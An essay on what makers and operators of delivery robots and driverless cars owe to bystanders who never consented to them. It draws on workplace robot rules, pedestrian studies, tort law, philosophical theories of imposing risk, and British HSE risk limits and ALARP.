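# Safety obligations to bystanders who have not consented to AI systems or been trained to deal with them

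## How a bystander differs from an operator

A bystander is a person who faces risk from an AI system without operating it, using it or having agreed to be near it. Someone walking past a delivery robot is a bystander, and so is a cyclist next to a driverless car. For decades hardly anyone was a bystander to a robot, because robots worked in factories that kept the public out. Driverless cars and delivery robots now work on ordinary streets. Ethics, accident law and safety engineering all bear on what the makers and operators of these machines, and the governments that allow them there, owe to the people already on those streets.

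OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes in its technical manual for inspectors how workers are usually protected from industrial robot arms. A fence surrounds the arm, and in most cases the robot goes into a safe state when somebody enters. A programmer who has to work inside the fence carries a three-position switch, and the arm moves only while she holds it in the middle position, at no more than 250 millimetres a second. Her employer should have trained her before giving her the job, and she should have shown that she can do it safely.

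A pedestrian may not hear a delivery robot coming up behind her. According to Bhat and Zhao (2022), in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, one common model, made by Starship, is about 55 centimetres high without its flagpole and has a top speed of 6 kilometres an hour, a little faster than most people walk. *Sound Matters* (2024), an experiment on how near a robot must come before people can hear it, found so short a distance for a wheeled robot that it suggests using this type where people would rather not notice the machine. People generally prefer a robot to approach from the front, according to earlier research cited by Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) in *When Exceptions are the Norm*. When a robot does make a sound, it may be to clear the way. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul walking alongside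 delivery robots. The robots rarely moved aside. They sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded voice, and people gave way.

### What the pedestrian lacks

A factory worker knows the robot is there, but a passer-by may not. A warning sign works in a factory because the hazard stays behind a fence, and anyone who reaches the fence also comes to the sign. On a street the robot moves around, and a warning helps only if passers-by notice it in time. Cheon and Shin often saw near-collisions and last-moment sidesteps in the busier of the two Seoul districts, which draws about 650,000 people a day. Most walkers there looked straight ahead, and very few looked down at the robot, which was 72 centimetres tall. In the quieter district, people had time to stop and watch the robots.

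She also knows how the machine behaves, or ought to. OSHA wants even people who merely work near a robot to understand the hazard and the safeguards against it. It lists unauthorized entry as a danger of its own, because the person who walks in may not know what the safeguards are or whether they are on. Every pedestrian is in that intruder's position, except that the robot came to her. A manual does not help, since the manufacturer gives it to the buyer. One blind woman whom Bhat and Zhao interviewed did not know whether to treat a delivery robot like a car, or whether she should wait for it. (Training is no cure-all either. Among human errors around factory robots, OSHA names over-familiarity as the most common problem: the worker knows the machine so well that she stands somewhere dangerous.)

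A worker agreed to take the job and a robotaxi passenger agreed to the terms of service, but a pedestrian has agreed to nothing. Companies use contract terms to restrict how people use a product and to limit their own liability, but those terms do not bind her. She has not promised to follow any instructions or given up any right to sue.

*Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) describes bystanders as people who benefit indirectly if at all, like someone who crosses a railway station while a robot cleans it. Customers who find a product too risky can stop buying it, and the lost sales push the seller to improve it, but bystanders lack this safety measure because they aren't buying anything. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a study of delivery robots in two neighbourhoods of one city, found that some shop owners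 blocked robot orders at peak hours because they were too busy, an option that people on the pavement outside did not have.

A pedestrian also has no emergency stop. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which the European Parliament lists as applying from 14 January 2027, driverless mobile machinery must, where relevant, have a remote supervisory function that lets a person stop it, and it must not run while that function is off. This protects the pedestrian, but somebody else controls the stop, perhaps from miles away. Another blind woman told Bhat and Zhao that she kept clear of delivery robots because nobody attended them and she could not tell whether they would stop. A pedestrian can try to halt a robot by standing in front of it, but this doesn't work if its sensors fail to detect her, which is when she would want an emergency stop.

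The worker can also escape the danger by stepping back outside the fence. Keeping clear is harder for a bystander on a pavement. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that several robots from the company Coco all rerouted at once while leaving their station one morning, and bunched together on the path. A runner, like the woman who filmed them, can step into the road, but a person in a wheelchair may be unable to.

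The plainest difference is protective equipment, since people don't wear hard hats and steel-capped boots on the street. Salvini and colleagues imagine an autonomous wheelchair that rolls over a frail old person's foot and badly injures it. They add that a pedestrian in ski boots might suffer only a minor injury from the same kind of accident.

Finally, operators and bystanders differ in how they can get compensation for an injury. In most of the United States, an employee injured by a machine at work can claim workers' compensation without proving fault, though she usually gives up the right to sue her employer in return. A bystander has no such scheme. She must find out whose machine it was and then bring a claim, often against a company that holds all the records of what happened.

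Because of these gaps, bystanders' safety depends more on design. EU law requires manufacturers to reduce risk in a fixed order: first remove hazards through design, then add protective measures against those that remain, and finally inform users of any leftover risk and the training or protective equipment they need. The last step reaches only users. The EU regulation also requires an autonomous machine, where relevant, to communicate what it is going to do and why to its operators, but not to bystanders. Bystanders are therefore protected only by the first two steps and by the operator's choices about where, when and how fast to run the machine.

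A bystander differs from an operator in how little she can do about the danger, whatever its size. This does not make a pedestrian's danger greater than a worker's, since she meets the robot for a few seconds and the worker is beside it all day. Salvini and colleagues review crash tests with child-sized dummies that found a low probability of injury from mobile robots of 80 to 200 kilograms at walking pace or below. But they warn against assuming that slow robots cause only minor injuries, because the existing measures of injury come from car crashes and factory robot arms.

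### People in between

An operator is the person or company that runs or supervises a system and ought to know its limits. A user is a person who chooses to use it. In EU machinery law, however, "operator" includes anyone who installs, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, and an "exposed person" is anyone inside the danger zone. The older law, the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), has the same two definitions. They are useful for engineering, because a machine can crush a mechanic or a passer-by, but less useful for deciding what anyone owes to whom.

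Several groups fall between operator and bystander. A robotaxi passenger is a user because she ordered the ride, accepted the terms and has a seat belt, though she has no training and cannot drive the car. A passenger in a friend's car is closer to a bystander if she does not know that software is steering. A safety driver, the employee who sits in a test car ready to take over, counts as an operator because she is trained and paid and can brake. She still depends on her employer to tell her what the software does badly.

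Employees who work near a robot but do not run it fall between operators and bystanders. At one of the Seoul sites, shop staff came outside to load food into the robots. Such employees know about the machine, may have had some instruction and can usually claim workers' compensation, but refusing to go near it could cost them their job, so their agreement is less voluntary than it looks. People can also be bystanders while at work, such as a postal worker who meets another company's robot on her round.

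Children lack everything the adult pedestrian lacks, and they may also be unable to read a warning or judge a risk. Friendly-looking machines attract them, so an operator cannot assume they will keep away. Salvini and colleagues describe a scenario in which children poke at a humanoid robot until it loses its balance.

People who cannot see or hear the machine face a different problem. Bhat and Zhao interviewed 17 people who were blind or had low vision, six of whom had encountered delivery robots on the pavement. One man in San Francisco heard something between bursts of traffic noise, and then his cane touched a moving box. Two others worried less about injury than about a robot breaking their cane, which they need to get around. Guide dogs are not trained to deal with robots, and one participant had heard of a dog and a robot that each stood waiting for the other to move. The sample was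 small, and the researchers chose people who had experience with robots, so the study cannot show how common such problems are. All the participants wanted robots to make a distinctive sound. A deaf pedestrian would not hear it, so no single kind of warning works for everyone.

### Terms from accident law

Tort law covers injuries between strangers. As Sarathy and colleagues point out, it does not require a prior agreement between the parties.

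- **Duty of care** is the legal duty to act with reasonable care towards people one could foreseeably harm. A company that sends robots along a pavement owes it to everyone who walks there, though it has never met them.
- **Negligence** is liability for harm that a failure of such care causes. Suppose the company knows that low sun blinds its robot's cameras, sends the robot out at sunset anyway, and the robot knocks a man down. He can sue for negligence, but he has to prove the carelessness.
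- **Strict liability** does not depend on proof of carelessness. In many US states a contractor who blasts rock must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall however carefully he worked.
- **A product defect** is a flaw in manufacture, design or warnings that makes a product less safe than the law requires, such as a drive shaft that drops off a nearly new car.

In 1962 Sandra Elmore's Rambler station wagon, with fewer than 2,800 miles on it, threw sparks from underneath, swerved across the road and hit Anna May Waters's car. Both women sued over the drive shaft, but the trial judge dismissed their claims before a jury could decide them. The California Supreme Court reversed those judgments in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969). It held that a bystander can sue the manufacturer and the retailer in strict liability, and that the absence of a contract is no defence. If anything, the court said,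 "bystanders should be entitled to greater protection than the consumer or user", because a buyer can inspect the car and pick a reputable maker, while Waters could do neither. An Arizona appeals court adopted this reasoning in *Caruth v. Mariani*.

This rule helps bystanders, but they must still prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. To show that a defect in the car caused the crash, Waters had a gouge in the road, a witness who saw the sparks, and a buckled drive shaft. When software makes a bad decision, there may be no broken part to find, and the evidence may be in the company's logs.

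### Who is driving

In a car, it is often unclear whether the person in the driver's seat is an operator. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE, provides the standard vocabulary and sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 2 and 4 matter most here.

At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed together, for example by keeping the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. People commonly call this driver assistance, although SAE reserves that name for Level 1 and calls Level 2 "partial driving automation". The human is still driving, even with her feet off the pedals, and SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) adds that she must supervise constantly and steer or brake as needed. At Level 4 an automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions,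 such as one city's streets. Its features "will not require you to take over driving", in the words of SAE (2022), whose example is a local driverless taxi. (At Level 3, between the two, the software drives but can call on the human to take over. At Level 5 it drives everywhere.)

The levels describe the role each party has by design, whatever that party actually does. In SAE's own example, a driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still has the role of driver. So a pedestrian depends on a stranger's attention when a Level 2 car approaches and on a company's engineering when a Level 4 car does, and she may not be able to tell which is coming. Pedestrians have no role in the scheme. Its three "primary actors" are the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle, and SAE's summary mentions pedestrians only in its definition of a public road. The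 levels also do not determine who is liable. An older summary of the standard, *Automated driving*, describes them as "technical rather than legal".

### Permission, safety and payment

Arguments about bystanders often mix three separate questions: whether anyone may impose the risk at all, how low the risk must be, and who pays when somebody gets hurt. Answering one does not settle the others. A company that compensates every victim in full may still have had no right to put its machines on the street. A robot that has a city's permission and meets every safety limit may still break someone's ankle, and somebody must then pay for the injury. *Elmore* dealt only with payment. Nobody in that case argued that Ramblers should stay off the road, or asked how many loose drive shafts per million cars would be acceptable. The Chicago incident raised the question of permission instead. ABC7 mentioned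 no injury, so there was nothing to compensate. Coco apologized for the inconvenience, but that did not settle whether the robots should have been on that sidewalk.

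## When it is permissible to put people at risk without asking them

Whether Coco's robots should have been on that Chicago sidewalk depends partly on when one person may raise another's chance of harm without her agreement, which is a much older question. Philosophers call raising that chance a risk imposition, whether or not anybody gets hurt, and almost everything people do qualifies. Someone driving to work might hit a cyclist, and someone making toast might set fire to the flat upstairs. Nobody can first ask everyone they might harm, so philosophers need a theory that distinguishes the risks people may impose from those they may not.

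### Is there a right not to be put at risk?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks how likely a rights-violating harm must be before exposing someone to the risk also violates their rights. Two simple answers fail. If every chance counts, nobody may drive, because any trip might kill a pedestrian. If only actual harm counts, a man who fires into a crowd and misses has violated nobody's rights. *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (Hayenhjelm and Wolff, 2012), a survey, calls the first failure the "problem of paralysis" and treats it as the starting point of the debate.

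Nozick considers one repair, a rule under which an act violates someone's rights if the expected harm to her, meaning its probability multiplied by its severity, reaches a fixed value. He can't find a principled value. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so it sets no minimum for certain harms from which to derive one for possible harms.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay *Imposing Risks* contains a case that shows that putting someone at risk can be wrong even when no harm results. A man plays Russian roulette on someone who is asleep. The gun does not fire, and the sleeper never finds out. In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith argues that the man has still violated a right, since no amount of pleasure could justify what he did, anyone present could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him.

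Smith then tests the cut-off with a smaller risk. If the bullet is in one of 100,000 six-shooters and the man picks a gun at random, the sleeper's chance of dying falls to 1 in 600,000. That is below a cut-off of, say, 1 in 500,000, but the man still may not pull the trigger. A cut-off causes a different problem when many people are at risk. In a case Smith takes from McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, someone can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, which gives each of a million people downstream a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If the cut-off is between those figures, only dumping in the pond violates anyone's rights. But if the risks are independent, dumping in the river has about a 63 per cent chance of harming at least one person.

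McCarthy drops the cut-off and holds that every risk infringes a right, though a good enough reason can justify the infringement. This makes the river worse than the pond, as it should be, but it also means that a man infringes his neighbours' rights whenever he makes toast, and that wanting toast is reason enough to do so. Smith finds it jarring that rights should count for so little. McCarthy also needs to explain why roulette with 100,000 guns is worse than making toast, and he borrows Thomson's suggestion that the roulette player intends to impose a risk, while the man making toast only foresees one. Smith replies that if the man's toaster is broken and somebody offers him a slice of toast to play the roulette, he still may not play, even though he wants only the toast.

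Smith proposes that we stop measuring risk by probability alone and also consider whether something has to go wrong for the harm to occur. If a toaster burns down a house, something has gone wrong, and an investigator will look for the fault. But if someone spins a revolver's cylinder and it lands on the loaded chamber, that is one of the ordinary results of spinning it. On this test, a driverless car that hits someone after a freak part failure resembles the toaster. A car whose software misreads a small share of pedestrians in normal conditions is closer to the revolver, even if it kills no more often.

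John Oberdiek, who has written a book and several papers on imposing risk, argues that the wrong lies in the victim's loss of freedom. He compares risk to traps laid across a path. A walker who happens to miss them all is unhurt, but she has lost safe routes she could have chosen. Smith grants that this would make pure risk a kind of harm, but he doubts that it helps separate permissible risks from impermissible ones, since the man with the toaster also leaves his neighbour a little less safe. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that without an adequate cut-off the paralysis problem "seems fatal" to a right against risk.

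### A district that carries more than its share

Suppose traffic kills 100 of a city's 1,000,000 people a year. A new automated system would cut the deaths to 60, but 20 of those 60 would be among the 50,000 residents of the district where the company tests it.

| | Test district (50,000) | Everyone else (950,000) | Whole city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year, old roads | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Deaths a year, new system | 20 | 40 | 60 |
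| Individual risk, old roads | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Individual risk, new system | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 23,750 | 1 in 16,667 on average |

If people have a right not to be exposed to risk above a cut-off, the choice of cut-off determines whose rights are violated. With a cut-off of 1 in 5,000 a year, the new system violates the residents' rights and the old roads violate no one's. With a cut-off of 1 in 50,000, both violate everyone's rights, and with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, neither violates anyone's.

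Cost-benefit analysis avoids this trouble by adding up expected gains and losses across everyone. It favors the new system, which saves a net 40 lives a year. It would still favor the system if the city counted each of the district's 15 extra deaths three times, since 45 is less than the 55 lives saved elsewhere.

The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* describes two objections to this method. It always allows a large enough benefit to one person to justify a loss to another, and it doesn't distinguish between taking a risk for your own benefit and imposing the same risk on someone else for that benefit. A woman killed in the test district gets nothing from the lives saved across town. Defenders of the method can reply that rejecting the system also kills people, since forty more would die every year, and they didn't agree to it either. Every theory that protects the district needs an answer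 to this reply.

### Paying for the risk

Nozick says a society can forbid a risky act, allow it if the person doing it pays whoever he actually harms, or allow it if he pays everyone he puts at risk. Nozick thinks the last option is the fairest in principle but very expensive to run.

In the example, people outside the district could compensate the residents in full and still come out ahead, at least on paper. If a life is valued at $5 million, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, each resident's extra risk of 3 in 10,000 is worth $1,500 a year. Paying that to all 50,000 residents costs $75 million, or about $79 from each person outside the district, whose own added safety is worth about $289 at the same rate.

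But together they make a net gain of $200 million a year, and the residents get none of it. In a real sale, the residents could have held out for a share. Nozick worries that when people cross others' boundaries first and pay later, "full" compensation leaves the victim no worse off but gives the other side the whole gain from the deal. One could respond by paying more than full compensation, though Nozick doubts that even this would justify unconsented acts whose benefits are only marginal.

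Money also does little for the dead. Nozick suggests that people could sell the right to whatever their estates would receive if they were killed to a company that buys many such claims, and enjoy the money while alive. They would then be paid for the risk of death rather than for death itself, which is open to an objection that Endörfer (2025) develops in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* with a case about air travel. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies. Each person under the flight path has a one-in-a-million chance of injury from falling debris, and Jeb is hit and loses an arm. Suppose $500,000 would compensate for the loss. A scheme could promise $500,000 to anyone hit, or it could pay everyone under the flight path only 50 cents in advance. Both offers have the same expected value, but it would be callous to tell Jeb afterwards that his 50 cents had settled the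 matter.

A bereaved family in the test district would be in Jeb's position if the company pointed to its $1,500. Endörfer's case is strong evidence that payment for risk cannot replace payment for injury, but it doesn't show that liability for the risk itself is a mistake. Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's version of that idea in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* and argue that it gives negligence law a better moral foundation.

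### What people would have agreed to

Perhaps it is enough that the residents would have agreed if asked. Nozick reports a proposal of this kind from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who held that people would accept a system that lets everyone impose "normal" risks of death on others, because each person gains the freedom to pursue his own ends and gives others the same freedom in return.

Whether the residents would agree depends on how much we assume they know. A resident who did not know which part of the city she lived in would accept, because her risk would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 16,667. If she knew that she lived in the test district, she would refuse.

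Critics also object that an imaginary agreement binds nobody. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* adds the case of children who die from other people's risks before they are old enough to impose any of their own, and so neither give nor get anything in the exchange. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982) makes a related objection about new technologies in places where people already live. To say that these residents "accepted" the risk is "to presume they made a deliberate choice that never took place". A defender can concede all this and treat the imaginary agreement as a test of whether the terms are fair, but the argument then depends on an account of what makes terms fair.

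### Trading risks

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the American legal scholar George Fletcher argued that liability for accidents depends on whether people put each other at similar risk. Two aeroplanes in the same airspace endanger each other to about the same degree, so Fletcher calls the risks reciprocal. An aeroplane also endangers people in the houses below, who do not put the pilot at comparable risk. If it falls on them, in his view they should be compensated even if the pilot flew carefully. Negligence fits the same pattern, since a careless driver puts other drivers at more risk than drivers ordinarily pose to each other.

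A pedestrian puts a driverless car in almost no danger, so Fletcher's theory of reciprocity strongly favours her. In the test district, it would let injured people claim compensation without proving carelessness, at least where the danger they face exceeds any they create. It does not settle whether the system may run, because Fletcher wrote about who should bear the loss. Reciprocity alone also gives two neighbours who blast rock beside each other's houses no grounds to complain, because the risks they impose are equal, even though both may be reckless. Fletcher can leave the overall level of danger to regulators, but they would then need a second principle to guide them.

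The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson extended the idea of exchange from payment for risk to permission to impose it. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which a fair exchange can override. Exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This criterion allows ordinary driving among people who all benefit from roads. It rules out the system in the example, which quadruples the residents' risk to reduce other people's.

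Moving the test to a different district each year would be a small change, and it would satisfy Hansson. The city can be divided into 20 districts of 50,000 people, so each person would spend one year in 20 at a risk of 1 in 2,500 and the other 19 at 1 in 23,750, which averages 1 in 16,667. Sixty people would still die each year, but over the full 20 years everyone would be safer than on the old roads, and nobody would face the extra risk permanently.

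The weak point in Hansson's criterion is the word "system", which a company could interpret as modern technology as a whole. It could then argue that the residents already benefit from that system, through vaccines and cheap electricity for example, so almost any new risk is part of an arrangement that works to their advantage. A defender of Hansson can answer that the system must also be equitable, and ask whether another arrangement would bring the same benefits while spreading the danger more fairly. In this case another arrangement would, since moving the test would cause no deaths. When no such alternative exists, it is much less clear what the criterion requires.

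### Reasons that each person could accept

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism forbids an act if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow it. A person may object to a principle only on the basis of her own burdens, so complaints from different people can't be added together. She also can't reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Contractualism therefore forbids killing one person to spare ten million people a slight discomfort.

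When an act is risky, contractualists must decide when to measure the burden it places on people. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before anything happens. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) supports this view with a case in which a million children face a deadly virus. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other fully protects each child with a probability of 999 in 1,000 and otherwise fails, so about 1,000 children will die. A parent who cared only about her own child might well choose the second vaccine, and Frick argues that we can therefore justify it to every child. Ex post contractualists look at the losses people will suffer. They choose the first vaccine because the second will foreseeably lead to about a thousand deaths, and a death is worse than a limp.

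In the example, each view gives the opposite of its usual verdict. Before the event, a resident can complain of an extra risk of 3 in 10,000. If the city rejects the system, a person elsewhere can complain of losing a reduction in risk of about 0.6 in 10,000. The resident's complaint is five times as large, so the ex ante view forbids the system, and 40 more people die each year. After the event, somebody has died whichever way the city chooses, and one death is as bad as another. Scanlon allows the number of people harmed to break such ties, so the ex post view permits the system. Critics usually object that ex post contractualism forbids too much. Endörfer notes that it would forbid even air travel, because the benefit to any one passenger weighs less than a severe injury to someone on the ground.

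Compensation alters both verdicts. Paying Jeb the full $500,000 would satisfy the ex post contractualist, and flights could continue. Paying each resident $1,500 might satisfy the ex ante contractualist. Endörfer objects that a view based only on prospects cannot explain why Jeb should get $500,000 after the accident when 50 cents beforehand was worth the same. Ex ante contractualists can add a duty to help the injured. Endörfer replies that if this duty is as generous as full compensation, ex post contractualists can rely on it too, and their view then forbids less. If the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still left without an arm or an income.

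Barbara Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, doubts that either view is workable. She argues that many contractualist principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risks. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, treats much the same dilemma as fundamental and defends the ex ante side. The example helps show how far Fried is right. Ex ante contractualism agrees with aggregation when everyone faces the same risk, because the option with the fewest deaths also gives each person the best prospects, but the two disagree when the danger falls mainly on a few people.

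Ex ante contractualism may not give the right answer in the district. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, examines the conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made famous in public health. He finds that ex ante contractualism matches common intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not in all, and that it may supply only part of an ethics of risk. Frick also treats it as one part of morality, so 40 lives could outweigh the residents' complaint, but the theory does not determine how many lives it would take.

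Others have tried to improve on the choice between assessing complaints before the harm and after it. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* counts both the harm a person suffers and the risk she lived under. On that view, a resident killed by the new system would seem to have a stronger objection than someone killed on the old roads, because she had also lived with four times the danger. Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk, the actual chance of harm, rather than by the chance estimated from the available evidence. The difference could matter a good deal for software. If a car's cameras always miss one kind of wheelchair, the company may estimate each resident's risk at 1 in 2,500, but a person who uses that wheelchair is in far greater danger and so has a far stronger complaint.

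### Automated cars

Philosophers usually treat ordinary driving as the standard example of a risk that people may impose on others. Bhargava and Berkey argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that it could stop being permissible. Their main premise is that a person must not use a means that imposes significantly more risk of death and injury on others when a safer one is equally available, about as effective and about as cheap. They count even a 5 or 10 per cent difference in risk as significant. They think the premise helps to explain why drunk driving is wrong. In their view, once fully automated cars are significantly safer and meet the other conditions, driving oneself would be wrong for the same reason, and a state could ban the sale of new human-driven cars.

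On this argument, whether a risk is permissible depends on the alternatives. That seems right, since a risk that was unavoidable in 1990 may be inexcusable later. But treating "others" as a single group creates a difficulty. In the example, the automated system is much safer for others on average but four times as dangerous for the residents of one district. A human driver there could fairly say that she puts her neighbours at less risk than the machine would.

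In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey argues that manufacturers should program cars to spread the risks of the road equally among everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason to do otherwise. In one of his cases, a bus swerves into the path of an automated car on a cliff road. If the car stays in its lane, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the bus goes over the cliff and kills all 31 people aboard, or about 28 expected deaths. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its single occupant has a 10 per cent chance of dying. A car programmed to protect its occupant above all would stay in its lane. Berkey argues that such programming would shift danger from richer people to poorer ones, because early owners will probably be wealthy.

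Reducing total harm is the clearest compelling reason to depart from equality, and Berkey accepts it even when some people end up worse off. So he would seem to allow the test district if there were no other way to save the 40 lives. If the company could save just as many by moving the test around the city, his principle would require it to do so.

Berkey suggests, without a full defence, that people who bring a dangerous machine onto the road for their own benefit should bear more of its danger than pedestrians and cyclists. If so, it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants from serious harm. This applies Fletcher's asymmetry to the car's design. It is hard to reconcile with the priority on reducing total harm, since sparing the pedestrian would leave more people seriously harmed.

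Berkey considers two replies from manufacturers in defense of selling automated cars that protect their occupants at the expense of others. The first is that large SUVs already do this to people in smaller cars, and few people think it wrong to sell them. Berkey answers that selling such SUVs is troubling too. The second is that even self-protective automated cars would make everyone safer than today, and that buyers may refuse any other kind. Berkey agrees that such cars would be better than no automated cars, but he thinks companies could use the overall safety record to persuade buyers to accept the alternative. His position is weakest on competition. He holds that every company has a duty not to be the first to sell self-protective cars, but that once one has done so, it is probably permissible for others to follow, because holding back would change nothing. Pedestrians would then be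 protected only until the first company sold such cars, so Berkey thinks the law should ideally forbid self-protective programming.

*Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2020) focuses more on everyday design than on rare emergencies. It quotes Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager, who said in 2016 that if a car can be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car", because it knows more about its occupants. Borenstein and colleagues worry that this argument gives a manufacturer a reason to keep improving protection for its customers, about whom it has plenty of data, while neglecting everyone outside the car.

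They also object when developers expect bystanders to keep themselves safe. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng advised pedestrians to be lawful and considerate around automated cars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the promise had been to eliminate traffic deaths, and that it now seemed to hold only if everybody else changed their behaviour. Some engineers have proposed electronic beacons for cyclists. A beacon might help a car that is bad at recognising bicycles, but the rider has to buy it and give up some privacy. If designers come to rely on beacons, a cyclist who leaves hers at home may be in more danger than she was before beacons existed. In the terms of the earlier theories, the cyclist is paying to reduce a new risk that the company imposed on her.

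Borenstein and colleagues add that public trials have gone ahead without anything close to informed consent from the people around them. As one remedy, they discuss requiring developers to show that automated cars are safer than human-driven ones for people outside them, though they knew of no proposed law that specified what would count as proof. The test district suggests that such a law would need to require separate figures for the area where the cars are tested. If the 20 residents and the other 40 people killed were all pedestrians, as the 100 had been before, the company could show a 40 per cent fall in pedestrian deaths across the city even though the risk to the district's residents had quadrupled.

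## Legal risk limits for workers, participants and the public

A law requiring separate figures for the test district would have precedents. Regulators of industrial plants and rocket launches already check the risk to individuals as well as the total risk, and they allow less risk to the public than to workers.

### Britain's limits on the risk of death

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates the risks that work creates, both for workers and for the public. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), its limits go back to an inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B, which recommended in 1987 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the idea to every industry in 2001. It uses one person's risk of death in a year:

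| | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable, if reduced as far as is reasonably practicable | between the two limits | between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1,000,000 | below 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE treats a risk in the top row as unacceptable whatever the benefits. The activity must stop unless its operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue the activity. The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". If these limits applied to roads, the annual risk of 1 in 2,500 to residents of the invented test district would be tolerable for workers but unacceptable for the public.

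HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", because it derived them for the activities hardest to control and most industries do much better. Recent figures in CIR Magazine's *Workplace deaths near historic lows in Great Britain* support this. The death rate across all industries was 0.37 per 100,000 workers, or about 1 in 270,000. In agriculture, forestry and fishing, the most dangerous group, it was 8.09 per 100,000, or about 1 in 12,400, roughly a twelfth of the limit for workers. Work-related incidents also killed 104 members of the public, around 1 in 650,000 of a population of about 68 million.

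An average like this can hide much higher risks to some people. In the late 1990s the public's average risk of dying from the use of gas was 1 in 1,510,000 a year, below even the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, which put their tenants, many of them young, in greater danger. HSE took enforcement action against these landlords despite the low average. Similarly, if a delivery company reported injuries per million residents, the figure could hide the risk to a wheelchair user who meets its robots every morning.

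Under HSE's separate guideline for disasters, an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from a government judgement about Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers considered the risk from the local industrial plants just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit other kinds of hazard.

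All these figures are policy, and HSE describes them as guidelines to use with common sense. In its current account of how it regulates, HSE states that it still relies on this framework, which has not changed. The limits on radiation doses are binding law, set at 20 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for the public. On the standard model, each millisievert adds about 0.005 percentage points to a person's lifetime chance of dying of cancer. A year at the workers' limit therefore carries a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and a year at the public's limit about 1 in 20,000.

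### The duty to go below the limit

Even when a risk is within the upper limit, British law requires whoever creates it to reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard that specialists call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, takes the definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of the hazard compares the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. For example, it would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees, but obviously not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

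This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a cleaning machine in a railway station exposes each of 10,000 regular travellers to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year, or one expected death every ten years. (A real machine should be far safer.) A better sensor would halve the risk and last ten years, so on average it would prevent half a death. If a life is valued at £2 million, again only for easy arithmetic, the benefit is £1 million. At £1.5 million, the sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under the British test the operator would probably have to buy it, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE gives no formula for gross disproportion, though it accepts a greater disproportion when the initial risk is larger.

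In most cases inspectors compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice rather than calculating costs and benefits. If a new technology has no recognised good practice of its own, the company should follow whatever existing practice applies, ask what more it could do, and do it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. But HSE tells its staff not to assume that a high standard is required because a few employers have adopted it, so a robot company would not have to fit the best sensor on the market merely because one rival had.

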